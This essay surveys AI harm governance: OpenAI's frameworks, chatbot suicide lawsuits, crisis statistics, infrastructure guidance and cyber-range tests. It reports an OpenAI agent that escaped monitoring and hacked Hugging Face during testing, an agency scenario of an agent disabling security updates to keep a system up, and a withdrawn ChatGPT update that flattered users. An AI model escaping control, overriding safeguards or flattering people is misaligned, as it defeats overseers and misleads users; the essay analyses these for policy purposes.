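OpenAI addresses some harms outside its main framework in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. The Model Spec prohibits using OpenAI's products to manipulate political views. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values, including honesty, minimising harm and respect for users' own decisions. The company also said that its current models did not yet fully reflect the new version. Users therefore cannot assume that a model follows a given rule in the Model Spec.

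Usage policies cover customers' conduct. A customer who runs a political campaign with ChatGPT may be breaking OpenAI's rules, and the company can investigate and close the account. OpenAI's *Safety* page for October 2026 includes separate posts on protections for teenagers and on disrupting "false front" operations. Usage policies work better against voice cloning than against biased hiring filters, because an employer may not know that its filter is biased, in which case an investigator would find no bad intent.

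OpenAI also publishes a system card, a report on testing and safeguards, with each major model. Its system cards have included results on self-harm, sexual content involving children, and bias, which it has sometimes measured with the BBQ test that Ren and colleagues examined. These reports let outsiders compare models, but publishing a poor score does not commit OpenAI to withholding the model.

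Neither of OpenAI's frameworks sets a level of bias, or of bad advice to children, at which the company must withhold a model, though it can withhold one for any reason. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are unacceptable, but this promise applies only to the risks that the framework covers. The framework has no tiers for manipulation to show when the risk becomes unacceptable.

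OpenAI once went further for a different kind of social harm. In spring 2025 it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, and afterwards said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a model's personality as reasons to block a launch. It promised to act on indirect measures or testers' impressions even when it had no precise test. This weakens the argument that a release rule needs an exact measurement. But the promise is vaguer than a threshold, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether OpenAI had kept it.

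### Changes after the Hugging Face incident

During testing in July 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company had not been monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

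The break-in fell far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the company sensibly treated it as a warning of what more capable models might do. A small influence operation could be a similar warning about persuasion, though the Preparedness Framework no longer has a category for recording it.

OpenAI's later changes mostly concern when safeguards apply. The 2025 framework focuses on the decision to release a model, but the agent broke into Hugging Face before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a safety review at each stage of development and says that frontier models should train without live internet access. It also says that OpenAI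 has held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's safety standards.

These substantial changes strengthen protection against cyberattacks and loss of control but add no social harm to the list. OpenAI said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It designated Astra as Critical while the rewrite was apparently still under way, and listed no new version among its safety posts between 7 October and 9 November.

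The list of tracked categories also affects who works on what. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, but the company denied this in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). Its spokesperson pointed to research leaders for the three tracked categories, which are cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement. Other staff work on persuasion and bias, but they have no threshold for stopping a launch.

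### The argument over a short list

OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get proportionate attention. Each tracked category needs a model of how the harm could happen, tests that staff can repeat on frequent releases, and safeguards that someone has tried to break. The safeguards can use a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much as the model activity it monitors. A company that applied its strictest controls to every harm in NIST's catalogue might apply them all poorly.

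A binding threshold also needs a reasonably accurate test. If a test for manipulation mostly detected clear writing, a company would delay harmless models and learn to ignore the results. Commercial pressure would make the results even easier to dismiss, because managers who want to release a model will look for any weakness in the evidence against it.

Mowshowitz objects that the framework covers only specific, named dangers that meet every criterion at once. This largely excludes slow social harms before anyone runs a test. Entrenched discrimination is not sudden and is hardly new. Weakened democracy might count as irremediable, but it has no obvious price or death toll, so neither harm gets onto the list even if researchers measure it perfectly.

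A company could reasonably limit its framework to catastrophes, just as OSHA leaves discrimination to another agency, if its safeguards against other harms had similar force. At OpenAI, the nearest equivalents are a specification that its models don't fully follow, usage rules that apply mainly after release, and test results with no published failing score.

Making persuasion a Research Category, as Mowshowitz suggests, would be a modest remedy because it would not block a release by itself. But it would commit OpenAI to developing threat models and better measurements for persuasion, and to reviewing the evidence periodically. OpenAI says in its newer framework that it still has to do this work on manipulation.

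## Psychological harm from chatbots

Psychological harm from chatbots is probably more established in safety practice than any other sociotechnical harm. OpenAI tests new models for it, California and China have written rules on it, and courts are hearing claims that it led to deaths. In January 2025, a group at the University of York argued that safety should cover psychological harm but not systemic harm, such as bias.

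### The York proposal

Fearnley and colleagues want safety assessments to cover psychological as well as physical harm. They treat safety as one part of ethics and leave systemic harm to the rest of ethics, so a system could be safe and still ethically unacceptable.

One of their reasons is that systemic harms don't fit the way safety assessors work. An assessor identifies a risk, works out how the harm could happen and judges whether the risk is acceptable. Systemic harms build up over years and depend on politics, culture and the economy as well as on software, so an assessor can't find them by examining a model's outputs. Like Albergotti and Tasioulas, they also worry that safety engineers would end up responsible for preventing almost every bad outcome.

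Social-media law provides a precedent for including psychological harm in AI safety. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". The Act also makes it a crime to send, without a reasonable excuse, a message you know to be false with the intention of causing non-trivial harm of either kind. In 2024 Australia passed a law to keep children under 16 off social media, partly because of concern about their mental health.

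The precedent shows that legislators can write psychological harm into a statute, but it is weaker evidence that anyone can trace the harm to a product. Many of the social-media studies that Fearnley and colleagues cite report associations, which may arise because unhappiness leads teenagers to spend more time online.

They define psychological harm broadly, as emotional or mental suffering or distress, including passing frustration. They don't require a diagnosis, because that would miss much of what users experience. A chatbot that frustrates users isn't necessarily unsafe, though, because the assessor must still decide whether the risk is acceptable, as engineers already do with minor injuries.

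This moves the hard decision to the second step, and the proposal doesn't specify how much distress is too much. Legislators have been more cautious. Fearnley and colleagues quote the European Commission's 2021 proposal to ban manipulative AI that was likely to cause physical or psychological harm, but the final AI Act requires "significant harm", a threshold that a moment's frustration would not meet.

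### A bow-tie for toxic output

Fearnley and colleagues use bow-tie analysis, named after the shape of its diagram, to show that existing methods can handle psychological harm. The assessor puts an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Preventive controls go between the causes and the event, and reactive controls between the event and the consequences. More detailed versions also record what could make each control fail.

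Toxic output from a chatbot can cause psychological harm, ranging from minor to major. In one case, a user asked Google's Gemini a true-or-false question about American households and got a string of insults ending in "Please die." One possible cause of toxic output is that developers don't monitor the system enough. More adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad output, can help prevent it. If it occurs anyway, the developer can limit how much people, especially children, interact with the chatbot.

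The example is only a sketch, but it exposes some weak points. More testing before release doesn't make up for poor monitoring afterwards, so poor monitoring needs its own control. Limits on use may prevent a second toxic message but can't undo the first, and putting the user in touch with a person might help more.

The diagram also suits a single bad message better than an attachment that grows over months, perhaps without any one message looking toxic. An assessor could make dependence the central event, but would then have to decide when it began. So some psychological harms, like systemic harms, are slow and hard to test for, which is the main practical reason for leaving systemic harms out.

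### The same method on a hiring filter

The middle column below uses Fearnley and colleagues' examples. The last column applies their method to the filter that marks down women.

| Part of the diagram | Toxic output | Biased hiring filter |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Too little monitoring | The filter copies an employer's past choices |
| Preventive control | More adversarial testing | Change only the applicant's sex on a CV and compare the scores |
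| Event | The chatbot produces toxic output | The filter passes fewer women than equally qualified men |
| Reactive control | Limits on use, especially for children | A person reviews rejected applications |
| Consequences | Minor to major psychological harm | Lost interviews and wages; eventually, fewer women in the occupation |

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 equally qualified men apply, and a hiring filter passes 210 of the women and 300 of the men. The women's pass rate is 70% of the men's. A rule of thumb in American employment practice treats anything below 80% as a sign of possible discrimination, so a tester could spot the problem before any employer used the filter. The tester can't tell which 90 women lost an interview because of their sex, but a reviewer could look again at all 790 who were rejected.

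The York argument is right about the last consequence, where the bow-tie method fails. If fewer women enter an occupation, the next filter is trained on records with fewer successful women in them, so the consequence becomes a cause. A bow-tie runs in one direction and cannot represent that loop. The number of women in an occupation also depends on schools, childcare and other employers.

But it doesn't justify excluding the filter itself, whose effect on applicants is fairly direct and easy to test. The overload argument doesn't settle the matter either. Safety engineers may know little about employment law, but they also know little about psychiatry, and Fearnley and colleagues propose that they work with mental health professionals for that reason. They say the same approach succeeded when safety assessments began to include environmental damage.

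Bias can also fall under their own definition when it causes psychological harm. They think it reasonable to suppose that people suffered some psychological harm when AI systems wrongly accused them of debt or helped to get them wrongly arrested. A woman who learned that a biased filter had denied her a job interview would probably be distressed too. If she never found out, she would still lose the interview but wouldn't feel that distress. An assessor who counted only psychological harm would therefore record less harm when employers kept their filters secret.

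### The lawsuits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024 over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide that February. Character.AI runs an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters. Garcia alleged that her son had become attached to one of them and withdrawn from his family, and that the company did not respond adequately when he expressed thoughts of self-harm. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the judge allowed most of the family's claims to proceed and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The ruling means the claims could succeed if the allegations are true, but it does not establish that they are.

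The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that they also settled four other cases, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available. The parties asked the court to pause Garcia's case while they finished the paperwork, according to *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The settlement did not resolve whether the chatbot caused her son's death.

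Character.AI had already barred users under 18 from back-and-forth conversations with its chatbots when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing legal, regulatory and operational difficulties. It planned a sale by the end of the year and said it would wind down the platform if no suitable bid emerged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026).

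Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide, and the case is still unresolved. They allege that ChatGPT isolated him from the people close to him and gave him information about suicide methods. They also allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were but did not end them (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) describes a court filing in which the company said that he had reported suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The earlier history suggests other possible causes. The referrals show that one safeguard was working as designed, but a user who triggers it 100 times may need a different safeguard.

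Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI attributed any harm to the teenager's "misuse" of ChatGPT. His parents describe the product as defective, which is closer to a malfunction. Classifications of AI harms by cause usually limit misuse to deliberate attempts to do harm with a system, a category that fits a suicidal teenager poorly.

On 3 February 2026 a judge grouped the Raine case with 11 others and paused them all until a trial judge could take over. OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). A Hindustan Times summary of the litigation in November mentioned no verdict in the case.

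Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In a separate lawsuit, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT gave her a 25-day plan to stop taking her medication, and that she died soon after her last dose. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI has since discontinued the model she used, GPT-4o. The number of lawsuits can't measure how often chatbots cause harm, because people whom a chatbot helped have no reason to sue.

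### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these rates correspond to roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

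The company used automated tools to look for these signs in conversations, and warned that the figures could change considerably as its methods improved. Rare conditions are hard to count because even a good detector can produce many false alarms. In a hypothetical group of 1,000,000 users, 1,000 are in crisis. A detector that catches 90% of them finds 900. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the other 999,000 users, it adds 999 false alarms. The total would be 1,899, nearly double the true number, and more than half of those flagged would not be in crisis.

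A larger problem with using these figures as evidence of harm is that any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are already in crisis. About one American adult in 20 reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year. OpenAI's estimates show how many people might need a good response from ChatGPT, but not how many became ill because of it or how many it helped.

### What the experiments show

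In a study by Qiu and colleagues, which Fearnley and Habli cite, language models played vulnerable users. Regular conversations with character chatbots worsened the mental state of more than 34.4% of these simulated users. Simulation takes few resources and can find dangerous behaviour before release without hurting anyone, but it can't measure how often real people get worse.

In a 2025 study, Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 adults to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. People who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign how much people used it, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot.

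In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues had people discuss real personal conflicts with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. The flattered group became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet trusted their chatbot more. This is good evidence that flattery changes people's judgment, though these effects are much less serious than mental illness.

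Kirk and colleagues, some of them at the British AI Security Institute, ran trials with more than 3,500 people and varied how strongly the AI tried to form a relationship with them. Participants became most attached to moderately friendly versions. A month of regular use had no detectable benefit for their psychological or social health.

Chatbots can also help people with mental health problems. Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested a purpose-built therapy chatbot in a trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Depression scores fell by about half on average among those who used it, much more than among those on a waiting list. Staff monitored the conversations for safety, so the result does not carry over to a general chatbot that a teenager uses alone.

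None of these trials shows that chatbots cause suicide. Suicide is so rare that a trial would need an enormous number of participants to detect an effect, and it would be unethical to assign people to a chatbot expected to make them suicidal. Courts will have to judge individual cases from chat logs, medical histories and expert testimony.

### New laws and new tests

The lawsuits helped persuade California politicians to pass SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over time. Operators must have a procedure to stop their chatbots producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. An operator that knows a user is a minor must remind them at least every three hours that they should take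 a break and that they are not talking to a person. From July 2027, operators must also report their crisis referrals to the state each year.

Unlike SB 53, California's law on catastrophic risk, SB 243 lets anyone injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and it sets no minimum number of victims. But the law still mostly requires procedures, and a company could follow its published procedure even if the procedure did little good.

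China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that its internet regulator released in December 2025 went further than California's law. It would have required providers to look for signs of emotional dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours and have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. The draft also prohibited content that endangered national security, so it combined protection for lonely users with political censorship. The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the start date approached.

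OpenAI had long tested its models' responses to suicide and self-harm. In October 2025 it added tests for emotional reliance and for mental health emergencies such as psychosis to its standard set for new models. OpenAI, which wrote the standard and graded the results itself, reported that its latest model gave the desired response in 91% of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Because these conversations were chosen to be difficult, the remaining 9% doesn't measure how often the model fails in everyday use.

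### Why bias has not followed

Identifiable victims probably made a large difference. Garcia and the Raines could tell legislators about a particular child and show them the messages he had received. Rejected job applicants often don't know that software ranked them, though bias cases can have named victims too. Derek Mobley sued Workday, alleging that its screening software helped get him rejected for more than 100 jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to be invited to join his age discrimination claim, which Workday disputes.

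Better measurement is a weaker explanation than it might seem. Clinicians have standard questionnaires for depression, such as the PHQ-9, which scores nine symptoms from 0 to 27. Yet when OpenAI asked mental health experts to judge its chatbot's answers, the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Pass rates for men and women are easier to measure. People disagree about which gap is unfair, but deciding how much distress is acceptable is equally difficult, and Fearnley and colleagues leave that judgment to the assessor.

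Both harms also have practical controls. A chatbot company can add crisis referrals, parental controls and age limits, and the maker of a hiring filter can test it on paired CVs and repair its data. The chatbot company is better placed to act because it runs the whole service and sees the conversation as it happens. The supplier and the employer share responsibility for a hiring filter, so each can blame the other.

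Safety engineers have also always counted the death of a child as a harm. California's law is mainly about suicide and self-harm, and does not mention the frustration and sadness that the York definition includes. Chatbot harm entered the law largely because it can lead to death, while a death can rarely be traced to a biased hiring filter. Protecting children from suicide also had support across party lines, while bias had become a partisan subject by the time the British institute dropped it.

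## AI and critical infrastructure

An AI system that disrupted a power or water supply could endanger many more people at once than a chatbot usually does. AI could cause such a disruption in three ways: someone uses AI to attack the infrastructure, someone attacks an AI system that the infrastructure relies on, or such a system is badly designed or operated. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) organized its 2024 guidelines around these three categories.

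### Three routes to harm

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, published the guidelines in April 2024. Paganini (2024), in *CISA guidelines to protect critical infrastructure against AI-based threats*, reports that the categories came from the sector-by-sector risk assessments required by President Biden's executive order on AI. The table applies the categories to a water utility.

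| Route | Example | Who could help prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack carried out with AI | A criminal uses a model to break into the utility's network | The model's developer and the utility's security staff |
| Attack on an AI system | Someone tampers with software that detects contamination | The software supplier and the utility's security staff |
| Failure of design or operation | The software stops recognising contamination after the utility changes its treatment process | The software supplier and the utility's engineers |

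Hogan Lovells' *DHS issues AI security and safety guidelines for critical infrastructure*, a law firm's summary of the guidelines, lists "statistical bias" among the design problems they cover, along with poor maintenance and relying on AI too much or too little. Statistical bias is a consistent error in one direction, such as always underestimating demand for water, so a model can be free of it and still treat people unfairly.

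### Guidance since 2024

DHS published a second document in November 2024. It proposed voluntary responsibilities for five groups, including cloud providers and AI developers, across the 16 US infrastructure sectors, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. Two months later, President Trump revoked the order that had led to the April guidelines.

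CISA and agencies in other countries have since published more specialised guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), on the hardware and software that control physical equipment such as pumps and valves. They warn that a model can become less accurate as conditions change, that false alarms can distract operators, and that staff who depend on AI can forget how to run equipment by hand. They also note that the AI used close to machinery is typically a predictive model, while language models are mostly used on the business side.

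In this guidance, "safety" on its own always means physical safety. The agencies chose this definition to avoid confusion with other uses of the word, and it suits engineers who need to know whether a valve could injure someone.

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little human supervision. Six agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States wrote the document, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They describe five types of risk:

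- Privilege: an agent has more access than it needs.
- Design and configuration: for example, the system checks permissions once at start-up and never again.
- Behaviour: an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody wanted.
- Structure: a fault in one component spreads to others.
- Accountability: nobody can work out which component or decision caused an error.

Many of these risks can arise with or without an attacker. In one of the agencies' scenarios, a criminal takes over a minor tool and inherits a purchasing agent's excessive access, which lets the criminal change contracts and approve payments. In another example, which involves no attacker, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require a restart, leaving the system easier to attack.

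The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but they also report that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The advice is not binding, and operators who already use agents for important work are not following it.

The 2026 guidance doesn't mention the 2024 guidelines or use their three categories, so it looks like a supplement rather than a replacement. Unlike in the 2024 guidelines, the agencies want organisations to manage AI security within ordinary cybersecurity instead of treating it as a separate discipline. This makes sense for stolen passwords and excessive access, but a cybersecurity team would not usually be responsible for bias, which the guidance mentions only in passing.

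### Attacks carried out with AI

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) reports that attackers increasingly use AI to develop cyberattacks faster and launch them on a larger scale. The best measurements of what the newest models can do come from the British AI Security Institute, which tests the models on simulated networks called cyber ranges.

One range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network. It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and the AI Security Institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all the steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, according to the institute, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

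Ten attempts is a small sample. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine combined successes about 18% of the time by chance. So the results suggest an improvement in those few weeks but don't establish one.

The second range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to power and water because it includes operational technology. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete it. But *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), AppSec Adventures' blog summary of the April results, notes that the model got stuck on the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment. The failure was therefore poor evidence that the model could not attack industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

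The April test was easier than attacking most real networks. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* points out that the simulation had no active defenders or defensive software and did not penalize the model for setting off an alert.

With no defenders, an attacker can try again after each failure, so a 30% success rate per attempt gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵). In a real network, the first failure might alert the security staff, who could then lock the attacker out. A bank with a well-staffed security team is much more likely to notice than a small utility whose only computer technician is off duty.

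The same skills can help defenders. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers exploit them. This is sensible, but a fix protects a utility only after the utility installs it, and operators of industrial equipment often postpone updates because installing them can mean stopping the equipment.

### Attacks on AI systems

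There is much less evidence of real harm from attacks on AI systems themselves. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a CSET study, examined cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 1,200 harmful events and near misses. Most of the recorded attacks on AI systems took place in experiments and hurt nobody. In one, researchers showed that flaws in Tesla's driver-assistance software could make a car veer into oncoming traffic. Most of the real attacks involved people bypassing a chatbot's safeguards.

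An operator might keep quiet about a successful attack or never discover it. Hoffmann recommends assuming that attackers will compromise some part of the system, and never letting an essential decision depend on a single input. For example, a water utility could check its contamination software's results against a separate sensor and a laboratory sample. This would also protect the utility if the software broke.

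### Failures in operation

Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues (2026) reviewed 333 sources on AI in engineered systems in *The AI Safety Paradox*, a report for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering safety. They found that AI improves fault detection, maintenance and safety monitoring in infrastructure but also introduces new ways for infrastructure to fail. They describe four general risks from advanced models: faulty or biased data, plausible but false output, loss of control over AI agents, and new opportunities for cyberattacks.

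People in AI safety have mostly associated loss of control with a future system that threatens humanity. Coldicutt and colleagues make the idea more manageable by focusing on smaller, local losses of control, which they think agents make a more pressing problem. An agent in a control room could do serious damage by pursuing the wrong goal for ten minutes, even if it never escaped the system it runs on.

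The review is better at identifying problems than at measuring them. Its literature search took 20 days and included news reports and social media posts as well as academic papers. Its two infrastructure case studies cover self-driving vehicles and finance, so they provide little direct evidence about power or water. The vehicle case study reports that the US road safety regulator opened an investigation covering 2.88 million Teslas after 58 reports of traffic violations.

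Hoffmann divides unintentional harm into AI failures, in which the system makes an error or produces biased output; failures of human oversight; and integration harm, in which a working system does damage because of where and how people use it.

In healthcare, the US state of Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. It mishandled conditions such as diabetes and cerebral palsy, and it miscalculated the hours for more than 19% of people in the programme. The state and the supplier found the error only after a lawsuit forced them to inspect the software. This AI failure caused sociotechnical harm and also threatened public safety, because disabled people lost a public service that protected their health.

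In transport, US investigators found many crashes in which driver-assistance software had handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. The driver was nominally supervising the car but could not have reacted in time, so Hoffmann treats such crashes as failures of human oversight.

Her example of integration harm is a system that Chicago's police installed to detect gunfire. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, a twofold increase, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911. This could have happened even if the system had identified every gunshot correctly, because the city had a limited number of officers to send.

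### Recorded harm and forecasts

In a random sample of 200 incidents from the database, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. However, she does not separate infrastructure from other uses. The database relies on journalists, who are more likely to report a fatal crash than a slow response to an emergency call, and it leaves out gradual damage that never appears as a single event. These figures therefore don't measure how much harm AI has done to infrastructure or through it.

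The documented harm is mostly limited to particular services and includes fatal car crashes, lost care and slower police responses. None of the cases above involves a city losing power or a contaminated water supply. The evidence for disasters on that scale consists of simulations, expert judgement and known weaknesses in the equipment. Neither Hoffmann nor Coldicutt and colleagues estimate how likely such disasters are.

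Since the Hugging Face break-in, cyberattacks by AI are no longer confined to simulations. This is a reason to take forecasts of AI attacks on utilities more seriously, although Hugging Face is not a utility.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

Many accidents happen without any component breaking. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, uses the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that the landing legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which the software mistook for touchdown, and it shut off the engines while the spacecraft was still in the air. The legs and the software both behaved as specified, but nobody had made sure that they would work together.

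Leveson's approach, system safety engineering, treats safety as a property of the whole system, including managers, operators, rules and maintenance. Dobbe applies the same idea to AI, arguing that nobody can judge safety from a model alone. The 2026 agency guidance on AI agents recommends two of Leveson's methods, System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for finding problems in advance and Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST) for investigating incidents.

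An STPA team starts by listing the losses it wants to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information each controller receives. For every control action, such as opening a valve, the team considers whether harm could follow if the action happened, failed to happen, came at the wrong time or lasted too long. Finally, it works out how each harmful case could occur and what would prevent it.

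For the faulty grid controller, the team would check whether operators could recognise a false reading in time to act on it, which testing the controller's accuracy would not show.

STPA takes a lot of expert time, and it doesn't produce a probability, so the operator still has to decide which problems to fix first. It also depends heavily on the initial list of losses, so a team that lists only deaths and damaged equipment may never consider discrimination, even if its analysis is otherwise excellent.

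### Model capability and harm

Hoffmann concludes that harm has so far correlated "only weakly" with what a model can do. Single-purpose systems caused many of the harms she cites, including the home-care cuts in Arkansas. If she is right, rules that select models by computing power will miss much of the harm.

She based the conclusion on individual cases and did not calculate a correlation. The cases also can't show how risky each use of a system is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a simple system causes harm once in 100,000 uses and people use it a billion times, resulting in 10,000 harms. A more capable model causes harm once in 10,000 uses, but people use it only 10 million times, resulting in 1,000 harms. An incident database would then contain ten times as many cases from the simple system, even though the capable model is ten times as dangerous per use.

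Given the 2026 evidence, model capability probably now matters a good deal for attacks carried out with AI. Hoffmann published her study in October 2025, six months before any model completed the British institute's 32-step range, so past incidents could not show the effect of that ability. The amount of harm will also depend on who gets access to the models and how well utilities defend themselves.

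Her conclusion is still convincing for failures of design and operation. A better language model doesn't change how likely an old grid controller is to misread a sensor. Laws and company frameworks that focus on frontier models are therefore better suited to addressing attacks than faulty equipment or bad decisions about how to use it.

### Choosing who loses power

Suppose a heatwave forces a grid operator to disconnect 200,000 households for several hours to reduce the risk of the whole grid failing. The operator has told a model to keep the cost down, so the model chooses the districts where it predicts the lowest compensation claims. These are poor districts, where people own less that a power cut could spoil and may not know they can claim.

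If 0.5% of the disconnected households rely on powered medical equipment, such as a ventilator, 1,000 households are in danger. Some will avoid harm because they have batteries or can get to a hospital, but deaths are quite possible.

The grid stays stable, the model predicted the claims accurately and nobody attacked it. In Hoffmann's terms, this is integration harm, and a search for statistical bias would find none. Under the EU's AI Act, the supplier could argue that the model is not a safety component because it only reduces costs.

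More invented numbers illustrate what different reviewers might recommend. Half of the region's households are in poorer districts, where the average claim is $20, and half are in richer ones, where it is $50. In the richer districts, 0.3% of households rely on medical equipment. The operator has registered 80% of such households in both kinds of district and could lend each registered household a battery that lasts through the power cut.

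| Plan | Share of cuts in poorer districts | Compensation | Households in danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's choice | 100% | $4 million | 1,000 |
| Cuts divided equally | 50% | $7 million | 800 |
| The model's choice, with batteries | 100% | $4 million, plus batteries | 200 |
| Cuts divided equally, with batteries | 50% | $7 million, plus batteries | 160 |

An engineer who checked only the grid would approve the model's choice. A reviewer checking only for discrimination would object that the poorer districts contain half of the households but receive all of the cuts, and might ask the operator to divide the cuts equally. An equal division would be fairer, but it would leave 800 households in danger.

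A reviewer concerned only with physical danger would ask for batteries, which do far more to protect life. But the poorer districts would still bear every cut, and probably the next one too, because their claims would still be the cheapest. Discrimination law might not help them, since poverty is often not a protected characteristic. Residents would have a stronger case if most also belonged to an ethnic minority.

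The physical-danger reviewer could also miscount the endangered households. People in poorer districts may be less likely to be on the register, perhaps because they see a doctor less often or the form is only in English. If the register covers only half of the medical households in those districts, the model's choice with batteries leaves 500 in danger instead of 200. To find this out, someone has to ask which groups the register misses. Researchers who study discrimination routinely ask this, but a safety engineer might not think to.

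An STPA team could catch both problems if it started by listing two losses: death or injury from a power cut, and an unfair share of power cuts for one group. It would notice that the model has no information about medical equipment, and could require the operator to check the register before disconnecting a district. It would also ask whether the person approving the model's plan has enough time to reject it. A more capable model would not help, because it would probably just be better at finding the cheapest districts.

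## Whether the two groups of harm compete for attention or feed each other

In the power-cut example, asking which households a register missed helped to protect lives. But many people who study social harms think talk of human extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), by a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes the editorial and asks why people shouldn't care about both.

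An essay in Breakthrough Journal, written after the Hugging Face break-in, similarly argues that the fixation on extinction has diverted time and attention from how people might misuse AI. If so, attention to one threat to public safety can reduce attention to another.

### Headlines about extinction

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks, another about immediate risks and a third about AI's benefits, while a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style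 of the New York Times to keep differences in writing from affecting the results.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes (capability), how likely they were within ten years, and how significant they would be (impact). The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed these ratings. A small P value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a large change, and the adjusted values correct for the many hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested.

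| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
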